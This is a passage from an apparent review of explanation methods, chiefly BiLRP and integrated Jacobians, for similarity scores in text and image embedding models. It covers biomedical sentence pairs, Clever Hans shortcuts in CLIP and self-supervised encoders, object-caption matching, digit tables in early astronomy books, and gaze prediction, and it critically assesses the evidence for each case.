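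The fall in correlation confirms that the model compares languages poorly, but it doesn't show that missed nouns and verbs are the cause. The finding probably doesn't apply to models trained for the task. For example, in the word-alignment test by Opitz, Michail and colleagues, multilingual E5 did far better than the general-purpose XLM-R with MaxAlign.

The third study used 100 pairs of biomedical sentences that five experts had rated. For the pairs with the highest predicted similarity, BERT and Sentence-BERT relied mostly on repeated words, such as "leukemia" and "leukemia" or "cancer" and "cancers". SGPT, an encoder built on a GPT-style language model, relied more on names of gene-regulating molecules, in pairs such as "miR-223" and "regulates". All three models were more accurate for similar sentences than for dissimilar ones. This is consistent with the models matching vocabulary, because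 two sentences can share many technical terms and still report different results.

Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that SGPT is better than Sentence-BERT at matching specialised vocabulary, but the evidence is thin. SGPT's correlation with the experts was 69.6 and Sentence-BERT's was 66.7, a small difference for 100 pairs. SGPT's five strongest word pairs also included "regulated" with "of". A better test would replace the molecule names with others and compare how much each model's scores change.

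### Shortcuts in image embeddings

A model can give the right answer for a reason that will not hold on other data. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used BiLRP to look for this effect in image encoders trained without class labels (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024).

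Their first case was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical scans. They trained a classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had only negative cases, and the other, hosted on GitHub, had both positive and negative cases. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. It made no errors on the NIH images but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub images as positive.

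BiLRP showed that the model rated two COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both had text printed on them. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that this explains the false alarms, since a model that relies on text would struggle to tell negative GitHub images from positive ones. This is plausible, but the error rate alone doesn't prove it. Every NIH image was negative, so the classifier could have learned any difference between the GitHub and NIH collections. The 40% error rate also comes from only 25 test images. Painting over the text and classifying the X-rays again would show how much the text matters.

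Kauffmann and colleagues also studied ordinary photographs, using CLIP and two encoders trained only on images, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity relied on a text logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck. For pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures, not the fish. They then trained classifiers on the embeddings to recognise 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They tested the classifiers on truck pictures with a logo added to each one, and on only the fish pictures that include people. The table shows accuracy in percent.

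| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | not reported | not reported |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is the most convincing confirmation of an explanation in this literature. BiLRP indicated that CLIP relied on the logo and the other two models did not, and adding logos substantially hurt only CLIP's performance. Removing the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text eliminated nearly all of that drop.

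The fish result is less clear. The encoder trained with labels also lost 2 points on pictures with people, so these pictures may be harder. CLIP lost 2.7 points, which is not much more. SimCLR lost 3.6 points and BarlowTwins lost 7.5, which is better evidence that these two models rely on people.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these tendencies to the encoders' training. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the centre often appears in both. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed text or a face often helps identify the right caption. Reading text in a picture is therefore a shortcut only in some uses, such as when someone searches for similar trucks and gets pictures with the same watermark.

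They found a comparable problem in systems that detect manufacturing defects by comparing a product's picture with pictures of flawless ones, much like a nearest-neighbour search. An explanation that separates coarse from fine image detail showed that one simple detector, which compares pixels directly, was responding to fine detail in the background. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths fine detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although image quality had improved. Blurring every picture before the comparison restored almost all of the detector's performance. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a pretrained network, lost less performance and also recovered with blurring.

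Eberle and colleagues had already used BiLRP to form a hypothesis, which they then tested. They compared faces using features from the 17th or 31st layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. At layer 31, the similarity came from just the eyes or the nose, while at layer 17 it came from more of the face. They suspected that the later layer had discarded details needed to tell people apart, so they trained simple classifiers on each layer's features to check. With 605 people to identify, accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31.

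They did not test every such finding. For instance, the similarity between neighbouring frames of a football video came partly from a corner flag that never moved. This suggests that the network is worse at recognising a moving player than the high scores imply, but they would have to erase the flag to measure how much worse.

### Objects in pictures and captions

Moeller and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to examine how CLIP matches objects. They selected photographs with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once and named in the caption. Pairing an object's name with its own region contributed positively to the similarity score in 97.1% of cases. Pairing the name with another object's region contributed negatively in 65.6% of cases, rising to 70.1% after they fine-tuned the model on similar photographs. They conclude that CLIP can lower the similarity score for mismatches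 as well as raise it for matches.

The first figure is strong evidence that CLIP links words to the right objects. The second is harder to interpret, because a negative contribution may only offset positive ones that are too large, as Möller and colleagues suspected in text encoders. A more direct test would be to erase the dog from a photograph of a dog and a bicycle. If CLIP does penalise mismatches, the photograph's similarity to the caption "a bicycle" should rise.

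Moeller and colleagues tested the matching by swapping one object in each caption for another. The table shows how often the score fell, and how often the contribution between the object's name and its region fell too.

| Captions | Score fell | Contribution fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, edited by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Hard Negative Captions, made from templates | 89.1% | 74.1% |

On the hand-edited captions, the explanations almost always changed in the expected direction. On the template captions, in at least 15% of cases, the score fell but the replaced object's contribution did not. In those cases, the explanation attributes the lower score to something else, such as the rest of the caption. This isn't necessarily an error, because the edit also affects how the encoder represents the other words. But a user who looked only at the replaced word would miss the reason for the lower score.

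The explanations also suggest a weakness in scenes whose objects usually appear together. For each of three CLIP models, Moeller and colleagues hand-sorted about 200 cases where less than a fifth of an object's positive contributions fell inside its bounding box. About half showed such scenes, including bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. In one model, the average share inside the box was 92% for sheep but only 7% for snowboards.

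A likely cause is that training only requires CLIP to pick the right caption for a picture. If snowboards nearly always appear with snow, the model can match "snowboard" to the snow and still choose correctly. Integrated Jacobians did well on the four-picture test by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, which fits this account because joining separate pictures removes the usual surroundings. But the explanation method could also cause maps to spread beyond a thin object such as a snowboard. Comparing CLIP's scores for a snowboard indoors and an empty snowy slope would help distinguish the two causes.

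### Tables in old astronomy books

Historians have used BiLRP to check a similarity model for which they had almost no labelled data. They wanted to find matching numerical tables in a collection of astronomy textbooks printed between 1472 and 1650. The collection has 359 editions and about 76,000 pages, nearly 10,000 of which contain tables. The same table can appear in different fonts and layouts, or span a different number of pages.

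Eberle and colleagues built a network for this task in two parts. The first part detects single digits and produces a map $a_j$ of where each digit $j$ occurs on the page. The second part has no trained weights and looks for pairs of neighbouring digits:

$$a_{jk} = \max_\tau\, \min\{a_j,\ \tau(a_k)\}.$$

Here $\tau$ shifts the map of digit $k$ by a few pixels. The minimum is high only where both digits are present, and the maximum allows for different spacing. Adding up each map over the page gives a list of 100 numbers, one for each pair from 00 to 99, and the dot product of two lists is the similarity score. The network can recognise "25" without having seen it in training, because it only needs to recognise the individual digits.

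Eberle and colleagues then explained the similarity score for two tables with identical content. The new network's score came from matching digits, even where these were in different places on the page. VGG-16's score came partly from table borders, and the model did not distinguish between different pairs of digits. They argue that this one pair was enough to establish that their network was better.

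One example can show that a model relies on borders, but not how often the model finds the right tables. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the new network is designed to respond to little except digits. BiLRP could still check whether the digit detector also reacted to letters or lines.

Later tests supported the conclusion. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2023), in *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, compared the digits detected by an extended version of the network with those people had marked on 11 fully annotated pages. The correlation between the true and detected counts averaged 0.87, and on the densest pages it was 0.93, against 0.49 for a text-recognition program trained on Latin books. They also tested whether the model could group 71 pages showing the sun's position in the zodiac, which is difficult because the tables contain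 only numbers from 1 to 31. It put about 90% of the pages in the right group, more than VGG-16 did.

The tests also showed that adding pages without tables to the detector's training data reduced the share of its response that fell on things other than digits, such as text and drawings, from almost 60% to 9%. People can also see this problem by looking at the digit maps, without using BiLRP.

### Predicting where people look

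In a 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide showed people a scene with a boy, a cake and several toys. When people heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before anyone had mentioned it, but they did not favour the cake after hearing "the boy will move". *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* tests whether pair contributions in four CLIP models follow the same pattern on the 18 original pictures.

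After each word, the researchers added up the contributions of all words so far at each object. They set negative totals to zero and scaled the rest to add up to 1. They measured the preference for the target by subtracting the average value of the other objects from the target's value. Before the target's name appeared in the sentence, this preference was 0.267 higher with a verb like "eat" than with one like "move". After it appeared, the difference was 0.033, which is not statistically significant. The pattern resembles human gaze, although no one had trained the models to predict where people look.

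The result depends heavily on how the researchers processed the contributions. With the original values, including negative ones, none of the four models showed a significant effect. The researchers also excluded a fifth model because the target's contribution in that model was negative from the verb onwards. They acknowledge that the effect may come from a simple association between "eat" and food, and that the human data have the same limitation.

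Treating the contributions as predictions is also a problem because later words can influence the contribution of an earlier one. The researchers encoded each complete sentence once. In CLIP's text encoder, a word's vector contains no information about later words, so the vector for "eat" contains none about "cake". But the sentence embedding comes from a final token that attends to every word, and the contribution of "eat" depends on how that token combines them, so "cake" can affect it. Both versions of a sentence end with the same object, so this influence does not necessarily explain the difference between the verbs. Encoding each partial sentence separately would rule out this influence.

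Even a perfect match with human gaze would not show that the contributions are faithful to CLIP, because a table of which objects commonly occur with which verbs might also predict gaze. Choosing the processing method that agrees best with people adds to the problem, because it favours human-looking maps whether or not they describe the model. One could test whether CLIP links "eat" to the cake by erasing the cake from the picture and comparing the drop in the score for "the boy will eat" with the drop from erasing a toy.
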